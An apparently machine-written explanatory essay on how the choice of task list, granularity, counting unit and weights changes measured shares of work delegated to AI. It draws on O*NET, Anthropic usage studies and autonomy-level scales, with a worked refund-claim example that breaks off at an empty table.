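# How the Way Work Is Split into Tasks Changes Measured AI Autonomy

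## What it means to delegate authority to AI

Delegating authority to AI means letting an AI system make decisions that take effect without a person making them again. Companies, researchers and governments usually measure how far this has gone as the percentage of tasks, working hours, actions or decisions that AI now handles. That percentage depends heavily on what they count. In sessions with Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, according to the company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Planning decisions cover what to build and what counts as done, and execution decisions cover such things as which files to change and which commands to run. The same sessions could therefore look mostly human-run or mostly AI-run, depending on which kind of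 decision is counted.

### Tasks, steps and decisions

A *task* is a piece of work with a recognisable result, of the kind that appears in a job description, such as handling a refund claim. A *step* is a part of a task, such as looking up the customer's order. The border between the two is a convention, and writers do not all draw it in the same place. Economists have usually treated the task as the smallest unit of work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call the smallest unit a step instead, and use "task" for a series of neighbouring steps that a firm gives to one worker to complete, with or without AI.

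A *decision* is a choice between real alternatives that determines what happens next. Approving or refusing a claim is a decision, unlike copying an order number into a form. A *planning decision* is a choice of what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished. An *execution decision* is a choice of how to carry out an existing plan. For a retailer, adopting a new refund policy is a planning decision, and choosing the wording of an email to a customer under that policy is an execution decision.

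*Authority* is permission to make a decision that takes effect unless someone reverses it. Suppose a retailer's AI system reads a claim and recommends a refund, but the money isn't sent until an employee clicks a button. The system has no authority over the refund, however good its recommendation. With the same analysis, it would have authority if the retailer let it send the money without approval, even if a manager could reverse the payment the next day.

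*Delegation* is handing a task, a decision or both to an AI system. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that use software tools to act on a person's behalf), defines delegation as the transfer of "task execution authority", a phrase that combines the work with the right to do it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation requires more than dividing a problem and handing out the parts, because it also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Authority can also pass at several points in a decision. In supply chains, according to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), an AI system already has some authority when it interprets and ranks incoming information, before anyone acts on it.

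The broad definition suits measurement better, because people often hand over the work but keep the decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with some experience of AI about 45 possible uses, from booking travel to managing money. In written answers, participants often wanted AI to do much of a task while a person stayed involved or had the final say. These are stated preferences about imagined scenarios, so they are weak evidence of what people do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in practice at the companies that build AI, where AI now does most of the research work while people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

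### Capability, permission and practice

The word "autonomy" covers three things, and an AI system can rank high on one and low on another. *Capability* is what the system can do unaided in a test. *Permitted autonomy* is what people allow it to do without their approval. *Exercised autonomy* is what it does in practice without human direction.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a capability figure alongside a figure for exercised autonomy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median *turn* (one stretch of AI work between human messages) lasted around 45 seconds, and only about one turn in a thousand ran longer than 42 minutes. These figures can't be compared directly, because five hours is how long a person would need and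 42 minutes is how long the AI ran. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without a jump at each new model. This is a better sign that use lagged behind capability, since new models should have produced jumps if capability alone had set the length. Anthropic attributes the growth to experienced users coming to trust the tool, but adds that bigger projects and product improvements probably contributed.

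The autonomy an AI is permitted can change overnight without any change in its capability. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in a mode where a second AI model checks actions in the user's place and blocks risky ones. Users who had already set a different default kept it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, organisations that use the product's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, are also an exception, and their sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise. A programmer in a hospital and a programmer in a shop can therefore run the same model with different permissions.

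People's formal control over an AI is also a poor guide to their control in practice. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take individual actions but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledged while making a case for dropping them. Even so, the high approval rate suggests that many users were clicking through by habit. Although they formally authorised every action, they seem to have done their real checking when they reviewed the plan. For reasons like these, Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, which depends on the model, the user's habits of supervision and the design of the product. A single autonomy figure for a model alone would leave out the user's habits and the product's design.

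Some organisations now rate an AI system's capability and permission separately. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme at ExxonMobil that rates each on a scale from 1 to 5. One system can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" in drilling data on its own, which puts its capability at level 4. The company runs it at level 3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. A second system, which helps engineers in oil and gas fields, has level 3 capability but level 2 permission, so it may only advise. A wrong choice of equipment is hard to catch beforehand, and nobody can undo it once the equipment is down the well. A system's permission level cannot exceed its capability level, but managers can otherwise change the permission level without retesting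 the system.

### Grading autonomy by the human's role

Many attempts to measure autonomy use a scale of levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for remotely operated undersea equipment, and follows it from there to the levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a widely used version for AI agents, which grades an agent by the role left to its user.

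They explain the levels by holding everything else constant. The model, the tools and the request stay the same (the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and only the user's role changes:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans the research, finds the reports and chooses the data. The agent suggests search terms and summarises when asked.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** The user and the agent share out the plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
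- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and does the work, and comes back to the user for preferences and expert advice.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on something consequential.
- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

Feng and colleagues propose placing a real agent on the ladder by first running it on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, it is at level 5. If it fails, the tester adds the help an approver would give, then the help a consultant would give, and so on until the agent passes. Its level is determined by the least human involvement with which it succeeds. This is slightly at odds with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, since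 an agent that fails alone for lack of skill will also get a lower level.

The procedure also shows why a scale of autonomy levels is not enough to measure autonomy, since each result applies only to the tasks, success rate and environment used. Someone who works with AI all day may be an operator when choosing a strategy, an approver when payments go out and an observer while the system files its records. To give that person's job a level, a rater must first specify which parts of the job to rate and how to combine the ratings. The same problem arises with a single piece of software. Zheng and colleagues note that in ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each component agent rates level 3 for capability, while the whole system rates level 4 because another agent breaks a goal into parts and sends each part to the right component. An auditor who rated only the components would therefore report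 a lower level for the same software. Zheng and colleagues recommend rating the whole system.

### Four choices behind every measure

Anyone who wants a percentage has to make four choices before collecting any data.

A *taxonomy* is the fixed list of categories into which the measurer sorts the work. A common one is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Work missing from the list cannot affect the result.

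*Granularity* is how finely the measurer divides the work. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist whose five steps are defining the business question, fetching the data, building the analysis, drafting the report and presenting the findings. Suppose AI carries out the middle three together and the data scientist checks only the draft report. AI is then involved in three of the five steps but only one of the data scientist's three remaining tasks, because the middle steps have merged into a single job of requesting a report and checking it. The division of work thus depends partly on the use of AI, and a list drawn up beforehand may no longer fit. Demirer and colleagues also caution that *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for, does not by itself determine how much of the work AI carries out. Among workflows with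 equal shares of exposed steps, AI carried out less of the work where those steps were scattered than where they were next to each other.

The *unit of measurement* is what the measurer counts, such as a task, an hour or a decision. In AI companies' records, it is often a *session* (a whole exchange with an AI system), a turn, a *tool call* (one action with a tool, such as running a command) or a token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes).

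*Weight* is how much each unit counts towards the total. A measurer can count all units equally, or weight them by the time they take or the money at stake. A measurer can also weight units without noticing. When Anthropic randomly sampled tool calls from its business customers, software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. But programming agents edit files repeatedly, so each programming deployment contributes many calls, and software's share of deployments could be quite different.

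Together these choices produce the *delegated share*, the weighted fraction of units that count as handed to AI:

delegated share = sum of (w × d) ÷ sum of w

Here w is the weight of a unit, and d is 1 if the unit counts as handed to AI and 0 otherwise. The taxonomy, the granularity and the unit of measurement determine what goes into the sum. The value of d depends on the kind of autonomy being measured, since AI may be able to do work that nobody allows it to do, or be allowed to do work that people still do themselves.

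### An example: refund claims

Refunds are a convenient test case because companies already have to decide how much authority over them to give an AI agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the judgement-heavy jobs that suit an AI agent. It also recommends involving a person in "authorizing large refunds" until the agent has proved reliable.

A hypothetical retailer handles 1,000 refund claims a month, each in eight steps. Without AI, an employee takes 25 minutes to handle a claim. The retailer is considering two ways of using AI.

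| Step | Minutes per claim before AI | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the claim | 12 for steps 1 to 4 together | AI | AI |
| 2. Look up the order | (included above) | AI | AI |
| 3. Look up the customer | (included above) | AI | AI |
| 4. Check the policy | (included above) | AI | AI |
| 5. Decide | 5 | People | AI under $50, people for the rest |
| 6. Reply | 5 | AI | AI |
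| 7. Pay | 1 | People | AI under $50, people for the rest |
| 8. Record | 2 | AI | AI |

Of the 1,000 claims, 900 are for less than $50 and average $20. The other 100 are larger and average $400. In arrangement A, an employee decides every claim before any money is sent. In arrangement B, employees see only the 100 larger claims before payment, and the AI system's approval is enough to pay the other 900.

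## Choosing a list of tasks: O*NET and its alternatives

The retailer's eight steps describe only its own refund claims, so they can't be used to compare the retailer with a hospital or to estimate how much of a country's work AI does. Researchers who want to do either need a single list that covers many kinds of work, and they usually take it from O\*NET. When they calculate an occupation's exposure, the tasks listed for that occupation form the denominator.

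### How O\*NET is built

O\*NET collects data on 923 American occupations. The current release of its *Task Statements* contains 18,838 tasks, or about 20 per occupation. A single task can cover a lot of work. O\*NET's sample task for survey researchers begins "Conduct surveys and collect data" and lists seven methods, from interviews to file reviews. O\*NET classifies a task as *core* if it has a relevance rating of at least 67% and an average importance rating of at least 3.0, and as *supplemental* otherwise. A researcher can therefore get two scores for the same occupation, depending on whether they include the supplemental tasks.

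Each O\*NET task belongs to exactly one occupation, so if accountants and nurses both write reports, each occupation has its own task statement. To show what occupations have in common, O\*NET adds three layers of broader *work activities*. The most specific layer has 2,087 detailed work activities (DWAs), which O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* groups under intermediate work activities (IWAs). O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs* lists 332 IWAs and places each under one generalised work activity (GWA), the broadest kind. O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* contains 24,087 links between tasks and DWAs, an average of eleven or twelve tasks per DWA.

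Most of the ratings come from workers. O\*NET's contractor, RTI International, draws a random sample of businesses and asks them to pass questionnaires to employees in the chosen occupations. Each employee fills in one of three questionnaires and goes through a short inventory of the occupation's tasks. For each questionnaire, O\*NET aims for 20 responses per occupation and may stop looking once it is sure of 15. Just 26 people supplied the information on the survey researchers' task. Where workers are scarce or hard to reach, O\*NET asks experts such as supervisors and trainers instead. When it last sought approval for the survey, it had used experts for about a quarter of occupations and expected that share to reach as much as 40% by February 2027, because fewer businesses and workers were responding. The results describe an occupation in general and are not designed to pick up every difference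 between, for example, a bookkeeper in a hospital and one on a building site.

O\*NET surveys about 200 occupations a year, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, and its *What's New?* page reports new task ratings for 205 occupations in August 2026. At that pace, surveying every occupation takes four and a half years. Release 29.0 had new task ratings for only 80 occupations, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, and at that pace a full round would take more than eleven years. O\*NET's summary of updates counts all 923 occupations as updated in 2025, but it includes updates that can be made without asking workers about their tasks, such as adding a job title from an advertisement or a rating from a machine-learning model.

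O\*NET's task list can also change when the work does not. Release 29.0 raised the minimum relevance rating for keeping a task from 10% to 25%, which affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, not counting the 80 occupations with new ratings. Suppose researchers find AI use in 5 of an occupation's 21 tasks, or 24%. If O\*NET drops one marginal task that nobody uses AI for, the share rises to 5 of 20, or 25%. The occupation now counts among those that use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, although nobody in it has delegated anything new.

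### From a conversation to an occupation

To score occupations by actual use, researchers have to connect records of AI use to the list. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, describe how Anthropic does this. Suppose someone asks Claude, the company's AI model, for a week of low-salt meals. The request becomes a data point about an occupation in four steps:

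1. **Sampling.** The researchers took one million conversations from free and individual paid accounts in December 2024 and January 2025. They left out business customers, and tried to remove conversations that had nothing to do with any occupation's tasks.
2. **Choosing a task.** Nearly 20,000 statements are too many to compare at once, so the researchers had arranged them in a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower groups below and 19,530 statements at the bottom. Claude itself picks a broad group for the conversation, then a narrower group, then a single statement, perhaps one about planning diets.
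3. **Finding the occupation.** Since each statement belongs to one occupation, the choice of task also determines the occupation, in this case dietitian.
4. **Counting.** A task counts as having AI use if it appears in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. The occupation's score is the share of its tasks that meet this test.

The request for a meal plan probably came from someone cooking at home, as Handa and colleagues acknowledge nutrition questions often do. Such requests raise the score for dietitians even when no dietitian has used AI. The method also doesn't account for difficulty, so a request for a basic omelette recipe can count towards a chef's tasks.

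Sorting causes other errors. If Claude makes a wrong choice near the top of the tree, it can't reach the right statement. At the bottom, occupations often have very similar statements, and Claude has to pick one with little evidence of who is asking. Handa and colleagues checked some of the classifications by hand, and got much the same results when they let each conversation match several tasks. This is good evidence for the broad totals, such as the 37% of conversations that involved computing and mathematical occupations, but weaker evidence for any single occupation, where moving two or three tasks can change the score noticeably.

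The data end with the chat, so researchers can't see whether the user adopted Claude's answer, corrected it or ignored it. This is the most serious gap for anyone interested in authority, because a task can count as done with AI even when a person made every decision that mattered.

Counting tasks also hides how unevenly people use AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3,000 different tasks in conversations from November 2025, roughly a sixth of O\*NET's list. Ten of them made up 24% of the conversations, and correcting software errors alone made up 6%. A score that counts tasks gives correcting software errors the same weight as a task that came up 15 times in a million conversations.

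### Mapping to activities instead of tasks

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft sorted 200,000 conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot into O\*NET's intermediate work activities. Many occupations share each of these activities, so the researchers didn't have to guess the user's occupation. For example, they could classify a request to tidy up a memo as editing without deciding whether it came from a lawyer or a secretary. They then used O\*NET's links between activities and occupations to work out which occupations involve the activities that people use AI for.

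They also labelled each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to teach someone how to use it. A single label would lose this difference, which matters for delegation because the user still does the printing.

With 332 activities in place of nearly 20,000 tasks, there are fewer chances to confuse two similar entries and credit the wrong occupation. But the evidence for each activity is spread over many occupations, some of which may deserve no credit. If students send most of the requests for editing, the scores of lawyers and secretaries rise too, whether or not any of them uses AI. Activities are the safer choice when nobody knows the users' jobs. A company that knows which employee made each request has less need of them and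 can keep the more detailed task list.

### Three ways to score an occupation

*Theoretical exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. The best-known version is from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, summarises their rule: a task is exposed if using GPT-4 could halve the time it takes. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied the rule to O\*NET's tasks and gave broadly similar answers. A task can meet this rule without being fully delegated to AI. A report that used to take four hours is exposed if it now takes two, even if a person works on it throughout.

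The share of tasks that meet the rule depends on how much extra software the raters assume. Autor and Thompson (2026) reproduce the main results in *Expertise*. A language model alone could meet the rule for about 14% of the average occupation's tasks. The figure is between 30% and 34% if tasks that need additional software count for half. According to Handa and colleagues, it is around half of all tasks with all such software in place.

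The result also depends on how many exposed tasks an occupation needs before it counts as exposed. Under the measure that gives half credit, about 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, but only 18.5% are in occupations with more than half exposed. Somebody could use the same ratings to report that AI will affect most workers or that it will deeply affect fewer than one in five.

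*Observed exposure* is Anthropic's name for the share of an occupation's tasks that it already sees people doing with Claude. Handa and colleagues' earlier counts follow the same idea, and they fall just as steeply as the requirement rises:

| Share of tasks required | Theoretical exposure (share of US workers) | Seen in Claude conversations (share of occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 80% | 57% |
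| 25% | not given here | 36% |
| About 50% | 18.5% | 11% |
| 75% | not given here | 4% |

Handa and colleagues compare the 57% with the 80% and conclude that adoption is behind the forecast. That may well be right, but the forecast 80% is a share of workers, while the observed 57% is a share of occupations. In the forecast, an occupation with a million workers counts a thousand times more than one with a thousand, but in the observed figure they count the same. This difference could explain some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the published percentages alone.

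*Reported exposure* comes from asking workers. In a survey that began in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, with five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". It linked about 9,700 respondents to records of their Claude use. In June 2026 it compared the three measures across occupations and found that reported exposure was consistently higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. The measures agreed to some extent on how occupations ranked, since workers in occupations with high observed or theoretical exposure tended to report more exposure.

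Anthropic offers two explanations for why workers reported higher exposure than it observed. The survey mostly reached people who use AI more than average, and people rarely do every task on their occupation's list. For example, if an occupation has 20 tasks but a worker does only eight, and AI can do four of those, the worker will answer "half". If Claude's records show only those four tasks, the occupation's observed exposure is four out of 20, or 20%. Both figures are accurate, but the worker's is higher because it counts only the tasks that worker does.

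Anthropic's survey question was about what AI *could* do, so it doesn't quite support Anthropic's further conclusion that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for". A worker may believe that AI could handle half the job and still do all of it without AI.

One reason for the gap between theoretical and reported exposure, as Anthropic points out, is that theoretical exposure is an upper limit on what is possible. Another is probably the wording, since a rule like Eloundou and colleagues' includes tasks that AI only speeds up, whereas the survey asked about tasks AI could do without help. Workers and expert raters could therefore agree about every task and still produce this gap.

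Reported exposure also depends on who answers the survey. People with at least 15 years of experience put AI's share of their tasks about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did, so a survey with more newcomers would give a higher figure for the same jobs. The gap may arise because experienced workers have knowledge of their own situation that AI can't easily copy, and Anthropic found some evidence of this.

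Researchers sometimes defend an exposure measure by showing that it correlates with another one. Schaal reports that Eloundou and colleagues' scores have a correlation above 0.7 with Microsoft's Copilot data and of 0.72 with his own index, which is based on different questions about O\*NET's tasks. Older measures agree much less, with a correlation of only 0.31 between one based on patents and one based on AI benchmarks. Even a high correlation only shows that two measures rank occupations similarly. One could still be twice as high as the other for every occupation, which would be a serious problem for anyone measuring how much work has passed to AI.

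Theoretical and reported exposure both estimate what AI can do, while observed exposure records its use. None of the three measures what employers allow AI to do without approval.

### What the list leaves out

Managers made up 23% of the respondents to Anthropic's survey, compared with 7% of American workers, but management accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers mostly using Claude for things other than management. The survey's written answers fit this explanation, since many respondents, especially experienced ones, named judgement and managing people as things AI cannot do.

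The 4% is hard to interpret, though, because the classification depends on a session's content, not the user's occupation. If a manager asks Claude to compare two suppliers' contracts and then signs the one it recommends, the session may well be classified as document analysis and not add to management's share, even though AI influenced a management decision. The low figure is therefore consistent both with managers making decisions without AI and with managers using it for separate parts of a decision. Schaal's index, by contrast, puts management among the most exposed occupations. It scores tasks on features such as how much human performance varies and how much training data exists, not on whether anyone uses AI for them.

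O\*NET lists some coordination work. Handa and colleagues found AI use in half of marketing managers' tasks, including market research and strategy, but not in coordinating trade shows. Coordinating a trade show can be listed as a task because it has a recognisable result. It is harder to write a task statement for noticing that two colleagues are working from different versions of a plan, or for realising that a project should stop. People do these things while doing other tasks, so they have no obvious place in a list of tasks.

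O\*NET's file of task statements has no column for judgement or accountability, that is, for who has the final say over a task or who answers for the result. Its eight columns hold such things as the occupation, the wording of the task, whether it is core and how many workers responded. A separate O\*NET questionnaire on the context of work asks how free workers are to make decisions, but its answers describe a whole occupation and not any particular task.

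Suppose a list has a single entry for settling customers' refund claims. Researchers would find AI use under that entry in both refund arrangements and give the retailer the same score, although employees decide every claim in arrangement A and the AI system decides 90% of them in arrangement B.

O\*NET's list also lacks tasks that did not exist when it was written. O\*NET's *Emerging Tasks* contains 338 new or revised statements that may go into future surveys. Analysts write them using workers' comments, research into new technology and information from professional associations. In one case, O\*NET used AI and experts to identify new tasks involving drones for 55 occupations. But 338 is less than 2% of the main list, and new statements have to wait for a survey. Until then, the list may have no entry for work such as checking an AI system's output.

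An outdated task list can make an exposure score too high or too low. Suppose an occupation has 20 listed tasks and AI does ten of them, for a score of 50%. If the job has since gained five tasks that are not on the list, the score is still 50%, but the true share depends on who does the new tasks. If people do all five, because the new work consists of supervising AI, the true share is ten out of 25, or 40%. If AI does all five, it is 15 out of 25, or 60%.

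### Whether a job is a checklist

Some economists object to treating a job as a list of tasks at all. Joshua Gans accepts tasks as the right starting point, but argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that it is a mistake to cross off the tasks AI can do and treat the rest as the new job. Employers decide which tasks go together, and they can regroup them once AI takes some over. His example is a radiologist who classifies images and consults with other doctors, while a technical specialist handles quality control. If AI starts reading the images, the hospital could give the radiologist both the consultations and the oversight of the AI, or split that work between two specialists. A study that keeps the old job boundaries would miss this choice and could overstate or understate the effect on workers.

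Autor and Thompson add that two occupations can lose the same share of their tasks with opposite effects on wages and employment. In their model, if an occupation loses the quarter of its tasks that needs the most expertise, more people can do the job, so employment rises while wages stagnate or fall. If it loses the quarter that needs the least expertise, wages rise and employment stagnates or falls. The exposure score would be 25% in both cases.

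A reader who commented on Gans's essay took the argument further, saying that an exposure score only means something if tasks are stable units that researchers can count, but the way an employer organises the work determines where one task ends and the next begins. Demirer and colleagues' data scientist, whose three middle steps merge into one when AI takes them over, is an example of this problem. The retailer could provide a more extreme example. Under arrangement B, AI carries out all eight steps for 900 of the 1,000 claims. If the retailer then rewrote the employees' job description to have two tasks, deciding the larger claims and investigating complaints about the smaller ones, AI would do none of the job as measured against the new description.

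This last example is also the best argument for a fixed list. If companies measured AI's share of the work against their own job descriptions, a company could change its figure by rewriting the descriptions, and nobody could compare figures across companies or years. O\*NET has made a similar argument to the government office that approves its surveys. It said that private studies of jobs serve particular purposes or workplaces, and that nobody can sensibly combine their results because the studies don't describe work in common terms.

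The objection is strongest against using exposure scores to predict what will happen to a job, and Gans directs it mainly at such forecasts. He recommends basing them on further evidence as well, including how long people spend on each task before and after adopting AI, and job advertisements that show new specialist roles. For comparing occupations or following a trend, the benefits of a list that employers can't redraw outweigh its inaccuracies, as long as the list stays the same. O\*NET's list does change a little. The tree that Handa and colleagues used had about 700 more statements than O\*NET has now, so anyone following a trend should use one release throughout, or recalculate the earlier years when switching to a new one.

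## Deciding how finely to divide the work and how to weight the parts

Once researchers have a list of tasks, they still have to decide whether to divide its entries further and how much each one should count. Both choices enter the formula for the delegated share, S:

S = sum of (w × d) ÷ sum of w

As before, w is the weight of a unit. But people often hand over only part of a task, so d, AI's share of the unit, can now be any number from 0 (people do all of it) to 1 (AI does all of it). For the exposure scores in *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the weights come from workers, who rate how essential each task is to their job. Dividing by the total weight keeps a job from scoring higher just because it has more tasks, or more that are rated essential.

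### One refund claim, four percentages

In arrangement A, AI does everything except decide the claim and pay the money. Suppose the retailer gives every unit the same weight, and sets d to 1 if AI does the whole unit and to 0 otherwise. The delegated share then depends on how the retailer divides up a claim:

| Division of a claim | Units | Units AI does entirely | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task: handle the claim | 1 | 0 | 0% |
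| Three tasks: investigate; decide and pay; reply and record | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The eight steps | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Twelve steps, with the reply split into five | 12 | 10 | 83% |

The five parts of the reply might be choosing a template, adding the customer's details, stating the outcome, giving the reason and sending the message. The work is the same in every row, and AI never decides a refund.

Splitting the employees' work has the opposite effect. If the retailer leaves the reply whole and divides the decision into five parts, such as reading the file and looking for exceptions to the policy, AI does 6 of the 12 steps and S falls to 50%. Measurers are probably more likely to split AI's work, because software logs each of AI's actions, while an employee's decision may leave one record or none.

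### When splitting makes no difference

Splitting a unit leaves S unchanged if the weights of the parts add up to the original unit's weight and the original unit's d is the weighted average of the parts' d, without rounding. Before the split, the unit adds w × d to the top of the formula. Afterwards, its parts add (w₁ × d₁) + (w₂ × d₂) and so on. Under these conditions, the two amounts are equal and the bottom of the formula stays the same.

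The twelve-step count breaks the first condition, because the reply has a weight of 1 as a single step but 5 when split into five parts. The retailer can fix this by weighting each step by the minutes employees spent on it before AI. AI has taken over steps that used to take 19 of the 25 minutes, so S is 76%. If each part of the reply takes one minute, the parts still add up to the original five minutes and S is still 76%.

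Using a cut-off violates the second condition, even when units are weighted by minutes. The next table compares the average with two cut-offs. One counts a unit only if AI does all of it, and the other counts the whole unit if AI does at least half.

| Division of a claim, weighted by minutes | Average | Only if AI does all | In full if AI does at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 76% | 0% | 100% |
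| Investigate; decide and pay; reply and record | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Investigate; decide and reply; pay and record | 76% | 48% | 100% |
| The eight steps | 76% | 76% | 76% |

The second and third rows both split the work into three tasks, but in different places. When replying and deciding are part of the same task, AI gets no credit for the reply under a rule that requires it to do the whole task. The average doesn't depend on where the work is split, so it is a sound measure of how much of the old workload AI has taken over. However, it doesn't show that employees decide every refund.

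### Cut-offs in published measures

Some cut-offs in published exposure scores apply to single tasks and others to whole occupations. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied the half credit that Eloundou and colleagues gave to tasks needing additional software. With no credit for these tasks, 5.5 million American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The number rises to 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

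The average score, weighted by employment, rises less than fourfold, from 0.15 with no credit to 0.56 with full credit. The number of workers grows more than thirteenfold because an occupation that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 adds its entire workforce to the total. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no evidence can settle how much credit to give, since that depends on how far unbuilt software should count today. Delegation is easier in this respect because an employer can observe how much of a task AI did and set d accordingly.

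Mouchel and colleagues also built their own index, using seven AI models as raters. Each model split a task into two to five subtasks, rated them, and then gave the whole task a single label based on the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time. This rule keeps a minor subtask from determining the label, but the label then doesn't reflect that subtask at all. Anthropic had recorded people using Claude for 1,288 of the tasks, yet the index labeled 159 to 304 of these as unexposed, depending on its version. Most of those unexposed tasks include some drafting or documentation but consist mainly of other work.

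Another cut-off is a minimum number of uses, and with this one, finer division can lower the figure. According to Mouchel and colleagues, a measure that Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic published in March 2026 counts a task only if it has at least 100 recorded uses. A single entry for writing reports, with 150 uses, would pass. If it were split into sales reports and safety reports, with 75 uses each, neither would pass and both would count as tasks without AI.

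The level of detail has also mattered in real data. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's data at the level of tasks and at the level of O\*NET's broadest activities. In this exploratory comparison, exposure was somewhat sensitive to the level, as Massenkoff and McCrory had also found. The paper then sets its estimates lower for the broad activities than for tasks, to allow for the loss of precision. That may be reasonable, but part of the difference between the two sets of estimates comes from this adjustment.

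### Breaking up compound statements

Sometimes a single entry in a task list combines different kinds of work, so researchers have to consider splitting it. A common example is "diagnose and repair heating systems". Finding the fault is mostly reasoning, while the repair is manual work in places that differ from house to house. A rater who has to give the whole entry one score must guess how much each half matters, and different raters will guess differently.

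*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), a George Washington University working paper, splits such statements using O\*NET's links between tasks and detailed work activities (DWAs). Each linked pair of a task and a DWA becomes a separate unit, which turns 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units, or about 1.27 per task. AI models from three companies then rated each unit on how much reasoning it requires, how much physical handling it involves and how far rules restrict the use of AI for it. When the models disagreed, each received the reasoning of all three and rated the unit again, and the majority rating became final.

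One of O\*NET's statements for chiropractors covers reviewing patients' histories, questioning and examining them, interpreting x-rays and diagnosing their conditions. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's method splits it into three units: gathering medical information, examining the patient and diagnosing the condition. The models gave gathering information the lowest score on all three scales, a difference that a single rating would have hidden. But they scored diagnosis the same as examination for physical handling, although interpreting an x-ray requires no contact with the patient. Splitting by DWA evidently doesn't always separate reasoning from physical handling.

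The new ratings differ considerably from older ones. Of the 6,769 tasks that GPT-4 had rated as unexposed for Eloundou and colleagues, 26.5% now fall into the category that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga call "digitally achievable". The category is broader than its name suggests, since it includes tasks that involve handling objects at a fixed workstation.

Splitting can account for only part of the change. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga name three other causes: AI can do more than it could in 2023, the new raters had more information about each occupation, and the models doing the rating were better. They don't report how much each cause contributed. To isolate the effect of splitting, they would need the same models to rate the unsplit statements with the same information.

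The parts of a split task also need weights. If each of the chiropractor's three units kept the full weight of the original statement, the statement would count three times. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, avoid this by dividing a task's weight evenly among its DWAs. This method preserves the total weight but assumes that a chiropractor spends as long gathering information as examining the patient.

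### Choosing the weights

Weights become harder to find as work is divided more finely. An employer may know how long a refund claim takes but not how long each part of the reply takes, so researchers often settle for equal weights. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) gives equal weight to the classes it combines because no credible figures for their size exist at that level of detail, but it repeats some calculations with employment as the weight.

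Other studies use a proxy for time. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in one version of their scores. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) takes its tasks from job advertisements and weights them by the order in which they are listed, reducing the weight by a constant factor from each task to the next. This order is a convenient proxy, but it may not reflect time spent, because an employer may list the most attractive task first, or the one that most applicants can't do.

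Massenkoff and McCrory had a language model estimate how long each task takes. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel and colleagues object that such estimates add another judgement that outsiders can't inspect. They also object to coarse weights, which treat central and marginal tasks as if they took equally long.

The choice of weight makes a large difference in the refund example. The next table uses the eight steps of arrangement A, assuming that employees now spend time only on deciding and paying.

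| Weight | AI's steps ÷ all steps | S |
|---|---|---|
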